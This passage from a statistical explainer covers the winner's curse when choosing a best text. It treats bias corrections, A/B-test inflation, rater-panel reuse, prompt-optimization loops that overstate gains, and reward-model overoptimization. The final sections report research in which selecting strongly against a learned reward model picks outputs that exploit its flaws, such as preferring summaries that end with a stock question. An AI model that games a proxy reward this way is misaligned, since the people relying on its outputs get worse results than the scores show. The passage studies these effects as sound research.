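Andrews and colleagues developed a correction that requires no assumption about how quality varies among the candidates. It relies on the fact that the winner's score has to be higher than the runner-up's. For any true quality μ, the possible winning scores follow a bell curve cut off below the runner-up's score *L*. The method looks for the μ that would put the observed score *x* exactly in the middle of what remains of the curve:

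$$\frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\right)}=\frac12$$

Here *s* is the standard error of a panel score, which is ten points in the charity's contest. The table applies the method to a winner with 75 points. A runner-up with 68 points is typical of that contest.

| Runner-up's score | Ordinary shrinkage | Conditional estimate | Hybrid estimate |
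|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 62 | 75 | 75 |
| 68 | 62 | 69 | 69 |
| 73 | 62 | 42 | 45 |

A paragraph that wins by 20 points would almost certainly have won without luck, so its score needs hardly any correction. If it wins by only two points, its estimated quality falls below 50, the average paragraph's score. A narrow win is evidence of weakness because a weak paragraph that wins by luck usually barely beats the runner-up.

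The conditional estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, whatever the true qualities are and whichever paragraph wins. This guarantee requires a wider confidence interval. When the runner-up has 68 points, the 95% interval for the winner's quality runs from 21 to 94, compared with 55 to 95 for the ordinary interval, which ignores the selection.

The hybrid method narrows the range. It first constructs an interval around each of the 16 scores, wide enough that all 16 contain the true quality 99.5% of the time. It then repeats the conditional calculation within the winner's interval. For the charity, this gives a range of 40 to 94. The guarantee holds on average over the possible winners, not separately for each one. Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid method as the default.

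They also applied both methods to US neighbourhoods that researchers had selected because children who grew up there had high incomes as adults. The uncorrected estimate of the advantage was 12.25 percentile points of income. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, with an average interval width of 3.58 points, and the conditional estimate was 8.19, with an average interval width of 21.46 points.

*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) objects that the hybrid method needs normal errors with a known or estimable variance, and that its intervals stay slightly too wide even when the winner is obvious. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a little randomness to the selection. They report that this selects almost as well as taking the top scorers and gives shorter intervals than existing methods. An organiser would have to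 plan the randomness before the contest.

The job-training trial shows that a disappointing follow-up isn't always a result of inflation. One of the 13 sites, in San Jose, raised participants' earnings by more than $6,500 over two years, while the other sites showed little effect. The US government then tried the programme at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was −$1,135. In simulations based on the trial, the best site's effect was too high by nearly $2,000. Yet in the actual data San Jose was so far ahead that the conditional and hybrid methods changed its estimate by at most $3. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the effects at the new sites really were different, perhaps because San Jose had unusually close ties with local employers. (The original report gave no standard errors, so they had to reconstruct them.)

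### One text or many contests

Suppose the charity has run 50 similar contests and wants to know how much better the winners are, on average, than its standard email. If one fresh rater per contest scores that contest's winner and the standard email, the charity can estimate this average with a standard error of 0.17. This takes 100 ratings, two per contest. Estimating one winner's advantage this precisely would also take 100 ratings for that contest alone.

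Estimating the average takes few fresh ratings per contest because the raters' errors largely cancel across contests, but one fresh rater's score for a single text has a standard error of 1.22, or 24 points. The charity could truthfully claim that its contests improve its emails by about 12 points on average without knowing whether last week's winner was an improvement.

The 50 contests help with later winners because they show what share of a measured lead is usually real. If the share is half, the charity can estimate the next winner's true lead by halving its measured lead. The winner's true quality would still vary around that estimate with a standard deviation of seven points, however many other contests the charity ran.

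Adding contests without fresh or held-out raters doesn't help because, as Chou and colleagues point out, it only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. In their study of 123 past Netflix experiments, they therefore used one part of the data to choose each winner and another to measure its effect. With this method, they estimated that a new rule for choosing winners would have increased the total benefit by about 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

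### Evidence from online experiments

Internet companies have the most experience with these corrections, because they run thousands of experiments and launch the changes that seem to work. Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, developed a correction at Airbnb for the total effect of all launched changes. If a company launches a change whenever its measured effect exceeds *c*, and the true effect is μ with a standard error of σ, the experiment adds an expected

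$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

to the inflation of the total. Since nobody knows μ, the company uses the measured effect in its place, adds up the result for all experiments, including those that failed, and subtracts the sum from the launched total. An experiment that lands exactly on the threshold contributes 0.40σ, and one that lands two standard errors away contributes 0.05σ.

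Deng, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that this correction applies to a group of experiments, not to each one. A reader of Andrew Gelman's statistics blog doubted that the correction worked very well. Gelman replied in *Use multilevel modeling to correct for the "winner's curse" arising from selection* by suggesting a multilevel model, which shrinks each estimate towards the others. A company can test any corrected total with a holdout, a group of users who keep the old product while everyone else receives the launched changes. The difference between the groups measures the combined effect without selection bias.

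Deng and colleagues randomly divided the users of each of 1,026 experiments into two halves and selected the 168 experiments with p < 0.1 in the first half. In the second half, which had played no part in the selection, the effects were generally closer to zero. The drop was larger in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. Very large effects needed proportionally less correction than modest ones, which suggests that the distribution of true effects has fat tails. A contest organiser who has split panels from many past contests could similarly fit a curve to the results from the two halves and estimate how much of a given lead usually survives.

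In *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, Kessler (2024) applied ordinary shrinkage to the features Amazon launched after experiments in 2023. The corrected total effect was 41% of the uncorrected one. One product group kept 58% of its measured effect and another only 20%, so a flat discount would have been wrong for both. The 41% is a model estimate that Kessler did not check against new data. In simulations, the corrected total was usually closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, and was further off only when the true effects varied more than twice as much as the model assumed.

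Mudd and colleagues tested estimates against 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Predictions from the uncorrected estimates missed the repeat results by 1.28 units on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this error by 12%, and their own method, which shrinks large effects less, reduced it by 21%. Ordinary shrinkage pulled the strongest results down too far, as Tweedie's formula would predict for fat tails. The repeat results are also noisy, so even perfect estimates would not have matched them exactly.

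In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026), Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues repeated tests of four popular website changes, such as rounded buttons and a shopping button that stays on the screen, in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users. All eight estimated effects were substantially smaller than the earlier claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction and one in the opposite direction. Kohavi and colleagues think the most likely reason is that many of the original tests were too small, though they allow that some changes may work better under certain conditions. Even with millions of users, they could not measure effects on revenue precisely enough in a practical time, so they used clicks and additions to the shopping cart instead.

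### Whether a Bayesian estimate needs correcting

Shrinkage is a Bayesian method that starts from a prior, a distribution of how good candidates usually are, and updates it with the scores. Mudd and colleagues trace a long dispute over whether such an estimate needs further correction because the candidate won. Dawid argued in 1994 that it doesn't, because the estimate already uses all the scores and those scores show who won, so winning adds no information.

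Yekutieli and others replied that Bayesian estimates can go uncorrected only under certain conditions. In Mudd and colleagues' examples, a company doesn't need to correct a Bayesian estimate if it tests many different changes once each and estimates the effects of those it launches, but it does need to correct the estimate if it tests one change several times and uses only the successful tests.

The charity's contest is of the first kind, since each of the 16 paragraphs gets one panel score and the organiser uses all of them. For the second kind, suppose the charity shows a single paragraph to five panels of three and keeps only the highest panel score. That score is 0.58 too high on average. Shrinkage with a reliability of 0.5 removes only half of the excess, leaving the estimate about six points too high. Shrinkage fails here because the charity discarded the other four panels' scores.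 A Bayesian estimate that used all five would need no correction for selection.

The two sides also disagree about what makes an estimate correct. Shrinkage is right on average over the paragraphs that the model might have written, but not for every paragraph. If a truly average paragraph wins with a lead of 1.25, shrinkage still gives it an estimated lead of 0.62, and it underestimates an exceptional paragraph with the same score. *MUSE* (2025), which designs experiments for choosing between treatments, uses a stricter standard in which the estimate should be unbiased for each option that might win. Otherwise an organiser could adopt an option that isn't worth its cost or overlook a useful one, even if the errors balance out over all possible winners.

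The stricter standard matters most when the prior is wrong. In the neighbourhood data, Andrews and colleagues found that true differences did not follow a normal distribution. Bayesian intervals that assumed a normal distribution should have contained the truth 95% of the time, but they contained it between 1% and just over 80% of the time, depending on the part of the country. But a method that is right for every possible set of qualities must allow for the possibility that the charity's winner is worth only 21 points, even though the other 15 paragraphs make that very unlikely.

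The Bayesian standard seems better for a charity that runs many contests with the same model and similar prompts, because past contests show what to expect and the errors average out. The standard is harder to defend for a single contest, or for a winner that differs from the rest. If a language model writes fifteen paragraphs and a professional fundraiser writes the sixteenth, the average of the fifteen may be the wrong value to shrink the sixteenth towards.

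Shrinkage can also overcorrect when the organiser chooses the winner partly for reasons other than its scores. In simulations by Mudd and colleagues, a company launched changes only if they did well on two measures, but then estimated the effect on just one. When the true effects on the two measures were correlated, ordinary shrinkage pulled the estimates down too far because it ignored the favourable evidence from the second measure. The same could happen if the charity's trustees choose among the top few paragraphs by their own judgment and their judgment is good.

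### From millions of users to a few raters

The main finding from the online studies that applies to panels is the cause of inflation. Andrews and colleagues stress that the size of the problem depends on how close the leading options are compared with the errors in measuring them, not on the sample size alone. A website test with a million users and a tiny effect can therefore be as reliable as a contest with three raters and fairly different paragraphs. Amazon's 41% doesn't apply to the charity, however, because it reflects the effects and sample sizes of Amazon's experiments.

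The corrections are less reliable with only a few raters. The average of three ratings on a scale with fixed ends may not have the nearly normal errors and well-measured variance of an average over thousands of users. The charity's error variance has a standard error of about a quarter of its value, which casts doubt on every formula that uses it. Berman and colleagues tested their methods with as few as 20 people divided between two options, which is still well above three raters. With yes-or-no outcomes, the hybrid intervals and those from splitting were too narrow in the smallest samples.

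A large company can also set aside half of its users and still choose well, and it has hundreds of past experiments to estimate a prior from. A first-time organiser has neither advantage. Analysts of online experiments usually shrink estimated effects towards zero, because most changes to a mature product do very little. Zero has no similar meaning in a contest, so the organiser has to shrink estimates towards the average of the candidates instead.

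The largest difference is who supplies the data. The users in an online experiment are a random sample of the people who will use the product, so pool bias is rarely a concern there, though it often is in a panel contest. Splitting, shrinkage, the bootstrap and the hybrid method cannot correct for it, because they all reuse the same people's ratings. So if the charity can afford only one check, a small fresh panel drawn from the mailing list is a better use of its money than more elaborate statistics on the office's scores, even though six raters leave an uncertainty of ten points.

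## Running many rounds against the same panel

The charity could ask the model for 16 revisions of the winning paragraph, have the same three people judge them, and repeat this for several rounds. Each round would then start from a text that the panel already overrates, and the model would write new candidates based on what these particular people rewarded.

### How one round's luck enters the next

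The winner of the first contest scored 75 but has a true quality of about 62, and about six of the 13 extra points come from the panel's lasting tastes. The revisions keep those six points because they resemble the winner. For example, if the winner is about a dog, most of its revisions probably are too.

Suppose that no revision is really better or worse than the text it came from. The raters' scores are as noisy as before, the effect of their tastes on those scores varies a quarter as much between revisions as between the original paragraphs, and the organiser always adopts the highest-scoring revision.

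| Round | Winning score, same panel | Same panel asked again | Winning score, new panel each round | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 68 | 75 | 62 |
| 2 | 83 | 71 | 77 | 62 |
| 5 | 90 | 79 | 77 | 62 |

After five rounds with the same panel, the score has risen by 15 points although the text is no better. With three new raters in each round, the winning score is still inflated, but it stops rising after the second round. Because panels differ in severity, each panel should also score the same reference text.

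In the example, the panel tells the model only which version won. If the model also receives the scores or comments, it can write more of what these three people like, and the effect of their tastes grows faster.

### What the theory of reused test data guarantees

Machine-learning researchers face this problem when they check one new model after another on the same test data. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes the worst case, in which someone who sees the score after every attempt can inflate it by on the order of √(*i*/*N*) after *i* attempts on *N* items. Ignoring constants, ten attempts could add 0.03 to a score between 0 and 1 on a test of 10,000 items, and 0.79 on a test of 16.

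The theory of such reuse began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014). *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) then simulated an analyst who tries to predict random labels from 10,000 unrelated variables. The analyst uses a holdout, data set aside for checking, both to help choose the variables and to test the finished predictor. The predictor's reported accuracy was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%.

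Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. In a panel contest, the holdout would be a second group of raters whose scores the organiser cannot see directly:

1. The organiser asks about a paragraph, and the program compares the main panel's average score with the second group's.
2. If the two are close, it returns the main panel's score, so the organiser learns only that they agree.
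3. If they are far apart, it returns the second group's score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget of corrections.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With a large enough holdout, all the answers are probably close to the truth, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the holdout's size, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than the square of that size.

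A panel is far too small for this guarantee. Suppose the charity wants ten answers that are all within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and allows for one paragraph that the main panel misjudges by more than 5 points. The theorem's constants require about two million raters in the second group. Recruiting 300 new people for each of the ten questions, 3,000 in total, would give the same assurance. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the constants for direct use, and their own experiment worked with looser settings, but for small groups, recruiting fresh raters is clearly cheaper.

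*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a method for competition leaderboards that publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This prevents entrants from learning from small fluctuations. The leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of entries and *n* the number of test items. With ten rounds as the entries and three raters as the test items, this is about 1, the full width of the scale.

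The reasoning behind these guarantees is useful for a panel, even though the guarantees themselves are not. If all the answers together contain *b* bits of information, they can lead the analyst to at most 2*ᵇ* different next steps. If each step carries the same small risk of misleading the analyst, the total risk is at most 2*ᵇ* times as large, so shorter answers are safer.

Reusing a test set has often done less harm than the worst case allows. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes new test sets for two widely used image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored 3% to 15% lower on the new sets, but mostly because the new images differed from the old ones. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cites a large study of Kaggle competitions that found little overfitting from reuse. But the image test sets contain thousands of items, so they are weak evidence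 that a panel of three raters can be reused safely.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The closest study of many rounds with a small set is *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* by Hu and Tang, discussed earlier for its test of the inflation formula. In its main experiments, a language model improves its own instructions for sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) or solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In each round, the model receives the current instruction and four mistakes it made while using it, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on a small, fixed selection set of test items and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang measured the real improvement on 600 held-out items.

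The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instruction they would replace, depending on the model and task.

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and tests for the main comparison before the first run. Each figure below is an average, in percentage points, over eight runs of 20 rounds. The selection sets have 16, 64 or 256 items, and the models are Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

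| Model and task | Real gain (16 / 64 / 256 items) | Final selection score minus held-out accuracy (16 / 64 / 256 items) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 18.5 / 24.2 | 17.3 / 8.0 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 19.8 / 20.4 | 16.6 / 5.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 0.0 / −0.5 | 13.2 / 5.3 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / −1.1 / 3.1 | 19.6 / 12.2 / 4.9 |

With 16 items, the final scores were 13 to 20 points too high, and with 256 they were 1 to 5 points too high. The reduction was statistically significant on every dataset except Banking77 (p = 0.058). Larger sets also produced better instructions on TREC, but there was no detectable improvement on GSM8K. On Banking77, reported scores in the 16-item loops rose by an average of 12.5 points while real accuracy stayed about the same.

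The inflation grew quickly at first, then more slowly. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points relative to the starting instruction in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. One likely reason is what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Once an instruction has a lucky score, a new one has to beat it, which keeps out bad changes but may also keep out good ones. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not isolate it.

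The inflation formula is also less accurate when the panel is reused. For changes adopted in the first round, a version of the formula that counts only winners that beat the current instruction predicted average overstatements of 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3 points for the three set sizes. The observed averages were 9.1, 3.2 and 0.1, though predictions for individual settings were off by several points. For changes that replaced an already selected instruction, it predicted 9.7 points with 16 items, but the actual overstatement was 5.2. The formula assumes new items in every round, so an organiser should not add up its results over several rounds with the same panel.

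### Two prompt optimizers

Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA and MIPROv2, two widely available programs for improving prompts. GEPA rewrites instructions after examining their failures, reuses the same validation set throughout, and returns the version that scores best on it. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA reported a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. On GSM8K, it reported a gain of 6.2 points, but performance fell by 0.9 points. With 256 validation items, reported and real gains differed by at most 3 points.

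Reported gains were still inflated when GEPA started from its own best earlier program. With 16 items, they were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Yet GEPA's real gains did not increase with the size of the validation set. At 2,250 evaluations, it had collected 91 programs with 16 items but only 9 with 256, so the larger set improved measurement but reduced search. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions whatever the set size, and the larger set clearly helped it on TREC, where the real gain was 11.4 points instead of 5.8. On Banking77 with 16 items, MIPROv2 reported a gain of 5 points but returned programs 1.6 points worse than the original. The inflation formula was only a rough guide for both optimizers. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, whereas MIPROv2's overstatement on TREC with 16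 items was 5.5 points against a predicted 9.0.

The experiment in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) is somewhat closer to a tournament judged by a small panel, because it used GEPA with a noisy judge and only 24 validation tasks. On 500 new tasks, the chosen prompt raised the score from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

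One remedy is to require stronger evidence before replacing the current version. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. It uses only items that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 when the new version is right and by 0.5 when the old one is, and the change is adopted if the stake reaches 20. A change that isn't an improvement has at most a 5% chance of being adopted, even though the test may stop at any point.

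Shawn compared this with keeping every change that raised the score on 40 reused items. In runs that contained one large, known improvement, the simple rule found it, but 30% to 42% of the changes it adopted were not real improvements. PACE adopted only the known improvement. In another experiment with no large improvement to find, the simple rule adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy.

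Hu and Tang's results for whole runs were less favourable to strict rules. With 16 items, a standard significance test reduced the real gain on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points because it rejected nearly everything. Choosing a version on half of the items and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below the simple rule on average, and a threshold calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points below. Neither average difference was statistically significant, but neither method showed any sign of a benefit.

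The two studies differ mainly in how large the available improvements are. Shawn's known improvement was worth more than 50 percentage points, which any reasonable test would detect. When Shawn reduced it to about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule gained 18. A strict rule protects a text that is already good but can keep a poor one from improving.

Shawn notes that the test also works with pairwise preferences, so a panel could use it, but a panel of three is too small. Three unanimous votes raise the stake only to 3.4, and a revision needs eight votes out of eight, or ten out of eleven, to pass. The 5% limit applies to each decision separately, and only if the raters didn't help choose the revision they are testing. If they first picked it as the best of 16, its lead is already inflated.

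### Measuring progress after a long search

Hu and Tang recommend an audit on items the loop has never used for selection, whatever rule the loop uses. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such items. In loops with 16 selection items, the audit removed the average overstatement of 10.8 points and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. It took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop used. The remaining error is still about as large as the average real gain in those runs, 6.2 points. Shrinkage, which needs no new items, also removed most of the average bias, but its typical error was 10.7 points.

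*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what to report once the search is over. Its method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of the best versions and splits a separate set of test items in half. It uses one half to weight each version and the other to measure the weighted average, then repeats this with ten different splits. In tests on mathematics and law questions, the winner's own score was on average 1 to 3 points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.2 points of it.

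That comparison favours SIREN because the reference value uses SIREN's own weights. These are almost equal: a version with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. SIREN's estimate is therefore close to the average quality of the shortlist, and part of the 1 to 3 points may be a real advantage of the winner. An organiser who will use only the winning text needs an estimate for that text. Freezing the finalists and bringing in new judges is still sound practice.

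### From test items to raters

The experiments by Hu and Tang, Shawn, and Zhang and colleagues use a set of test items with fixed answers in place of a panel. Each answer is right or wrong, so rater taste has no effect, and the selection items come from the same source as the held-out ones, so there is no pool bias. The error from the particular choice of items stays the same for the whole run, whereas a panel's error is partly lasting taste and partly noise that changes every time. We therefore can't predict from the overstatement of 13 to 20 points with 16 items how much a panel of any given size will overstate the quality of its winner.

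People's judgments also change as they go, unlike fixed answers. For *WarBias* (2026), a collection of test sentences about stereotypes, volunteers accepted or rejected sentences one card at a time. All six people who reviewed 40 or more cards rejected fewer after their twentieth card than before it. If the charity's raters also grow more lenient, their scores will rise from round to round even if the paragraphs stay the same. This is another reason to include the reference text in every round.

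### Rotating raters and limiting what the model learns

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) advises organisers of repeated competitions to keep several test sets and, after each round, to use the old test set only for development. The charity can similarly recruit a new group of raters to judge each round, while earlier groups help with drafts but no longer provide the score.

Rotation also removes the protection of lock-in. In a small experiment with three runs and 64 items, Hu and Tang drew new selection items in every round. The loops adopted 33 changes instead of 16, a larger share of them harmful (39% against 25%), and the final gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. The difference in harmful changes could easily be due to chance, but the result suggests caution about adopting every revision that a new panel prefers.

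A margin can replace the lost protection. If revisions are usually somewhat worse than the current text, the best rule for a single revision judged by new raters is to adopt it only if

$$\text{measured gain} > \text{average loss}\times\frac{\text{error variance of the measured gain}}{\text{variance of true gains}}$$

Suppose the charity's revisions are 2 points worse on average, their true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25), and taste and noise are as in the five-round example. If each new rater scores both texts, the error variance is about 118 with three raters and 30 with twelve. The charity should then adopt a revision only if it leads by more than 9 points with three raters, but a lead of 2 or 3 points is enough with twelve. Calibrated rules of this kind helped in Hu and Tang's experiments when every decision used new items. With 16 items, always taking the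 apparent improvement lowered real accuracy by 0.47 points per decision, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better.

The organiser can also limit what the model learns about the voters. Naming the winner among 16 paragraphs reveals 4 bits of information, while a sheet of 48 scores from 0 to 100 can reveal about 320. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) goes further, with a holdout that returns only yes or no. But withholding all comments would lose useful feedback, since a comment may point out a factual error or a confusing sentence that would bother every reader.

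The better solution is to have some people comment and others vote. If a commenter's love of dogs leads the model to write about dogs, voters who don't share it have no reason to reward the change. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers who refine prompts separate exploration, selection and evaluation, rather than repeatedly use the whole dataset for all three. In their main comparison, Hu and Tang also took the mistakes they showed the model from a separate pool.

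With 30 people from the mailing list, for example, the charity could ask six for comments, have four groups of three judge one round each, and keep twelve for the audit. Those twelve would score only the starting text and the final one, in random order, and their estimate of the improvement would have a standard error of about seven points. If the charity runs another round because the result is disappointing, it needs new people for the next audit.

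## Replacing the panel with a model trained on its votes

A language model can write a thousand fundraising paragraphs in minutes, but the charity's three raters can't read them all. If the raters have voted on enough earlier paragraphs, the charity can train a reward model on those votes, use it to score all thousand, and keep the highest-scoring one. Choosing from so many paragraphs selects much more strongly than the panel could, but it also makes the winner more likely to have won because of an error in the reward model.

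### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues built their reward model from a language model that could already write summaries, adding an output layer that produces a single number, the reward. They trained it on pairs of summaries for which a labeler had picked the better one. For each pair, the training procedure calculates a loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)}}$$

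Here $r_w$ is the reward of the summary the labeler preferred and $r_l$ is the reward of the other. The loss is 0.69 if the two rewards are equal, 0.13 if the preferred summary scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss. This is a Bradley-Terry fit in which the strengths are calculated from the text, so the reward model can score a paragraph that nobody has compared with anything. Only differences between rewards affect the loss, so the rewards have no natural zero, and the charity couldn't convert a reward of 3 into a number of points that readers would give.

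With enough votes, most of the momentary noise averages out, because nothing in the text predicts a rater's lapse of attention, but the raters' tastes remain. If the raters love dogs, the reward model learns to give dog paragraphs high rewards and scores all thousand candidates that way. It also learns any preference that the whole pool shares. With only three raters, accuracy could drop much more on new people than it did in the InstructGPT test on held-out labelers.

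The reward model adds errors of its own. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve existing summaries and then checked whether the reward model scored the improved versions higher. When the improved version was longer, their larger reward model scored it higher 89% of the time, and people preferred it equally often. When the improved version was shorter, the model scored it higher 66% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. (These figures are from the appendix. For shorter versions, the main text gives 62.6% for the model and 76.4% for people.) Their smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added at the end.

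### Measuring how strongly a contest selects

Researchers measure the strength of selection by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if selection leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged and grows as selection concentrates on fewer of them. For best-of-n, it is

$$K=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

To derive this, let *u* be the share of all possible outputs that score lower than a given one. Before selection, every value of *u* from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An output at *u* wins if the other *n* − 1 candidates score lower, so the winner's density at *u* is $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average logarithm of this density over the winners:

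$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

For 16 candidates, this is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84. The calculation assumes that no two outputs tie, and otherwise the formula gives an upper limit. Many results use the square root of the divergence, *d*:

| Candidates | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K* | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.17 | 5.91 | 8.21 | 10.00 |
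| *d* | 0.80 | 1.35 | 1.78 | 2.43 | 2.87 | 3.16 |

### The 2022 experiment with a simulated judge

Measuring how true quality changes over thousands of candidates would take a very large number of human votes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as true quality. They labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs by marking the output with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these labels, selected outputs with the proxies and scored the winners with the gold model.

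As the number of candidates grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gold score's gain over an unselected output followed the curve

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β how strongly the improvement reverses. The curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α = 1 and β = 0.3, for example, the peak comes at about 43 candidates, and the whole gain is gone at about 180,000. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their winners got worse more slowly.

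One of their examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 candidates, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Most people would prefer the sponge, so even the gold model is a flawed stand-in for human judgment.

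With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing (a loss of 0.693). The average loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes, but 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Above about 2,000, more data produced better winners and less overoptimization, which means selecting so strongly on a proxy that true quality suffers. A bracket among 16 paragraphs produces 45 votes, so the charity would need about 44 such contests to collect 2,000. A newer model trained for this one task might need fewer votes.

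A better writing model didn't prevent overfitting. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter one, the outputs were better from the start and gained less from selection, but their quality peaked at almost the same divergence.

A similar curve, *d*(α − β ln *d*), fit the results of reinforcement learning, which trains the writing model itself to produce outputs with high rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve also fits methods that train a writing model on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the outputs in that study.

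### Overoptimization with human judges

Stiennon and colleagues had already found this rise and fall with human labelers. They trained summarization models to varying degrees against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With stronger training, labelers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually labelers tended to prefer the summaries with lower rewards.

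This decline came from reinforcement learning, which can move much further from the original outputs than best-of-n. One of the strongly trained models had a divergence of 250, whereas the best of 2,048 candidates, the most that Stiennon and colleagues tried, has a divergence of 6.6. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because reinforcement learning diverges more for the same improvement. At the same average reward, however, labelers found the outputs of the two methods about equally good. Best-of-n should therefore show the same decline if it reaches equally high rewards, but reaching them could take an impractical number of candidates.

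Labelers also judged best-of-n winners chosen by ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Quality peaked at a smaller n and a much lower level than with the reward models. With a poor measure of quality, adding candidates can therefore make the winner worse even in a best-of-n contest of ordinary size.

The labelers in these tests came from the same closely trained group that supplied the comparisons, so the decline shows errors that the reward model added but not any bias the group shared.

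### How much selection the votes can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a law for the largest gain in true quality that *M* comparisons can support when the divergence may not exceed *K*:

$$\text{achievable gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\ln M,\;K\}}$$

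In the model, the true quality of each possible output is drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction *p* of all outputs is relevant to any given prompt. The proof first shows that neither *K* nor *M* allows a gain above the limit, then describes a contest that comes close to it.

The limit from *K* holds however much the chooser knows. For any positive number *t*, a general inequality about divergence gives

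$$t\times\text{gain}\;\le\;K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

Dividing by *t* and setting *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which minimizes the right side, shows that the gain is at most σ√(2*K*). For the best of 16, this limit is 1.92σ, fairly close to the exact gain with perfect scores, κ(16) = 1.77σ.

*M* limits the gain because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different outputs. The votes contain no information about other outputs, so choosing one that nobody compared gains nothing on average. The best possible choice is the top one among the relevant outputs that people have compared. The expected maximum of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)).

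To come close to these limits, the organiser takes about √(2*M*) outputs, compares every pair once and ranks the outputs by their share of wins. The organiser then draws about $e^K$ of the relevant ones at random and keeps the highest-ranked one. When *K* and *M* are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit. Noisy votes don't change how the gain grows, because each output's share of wins averages over many comparisons, but it takes more votes for this growth to appear.

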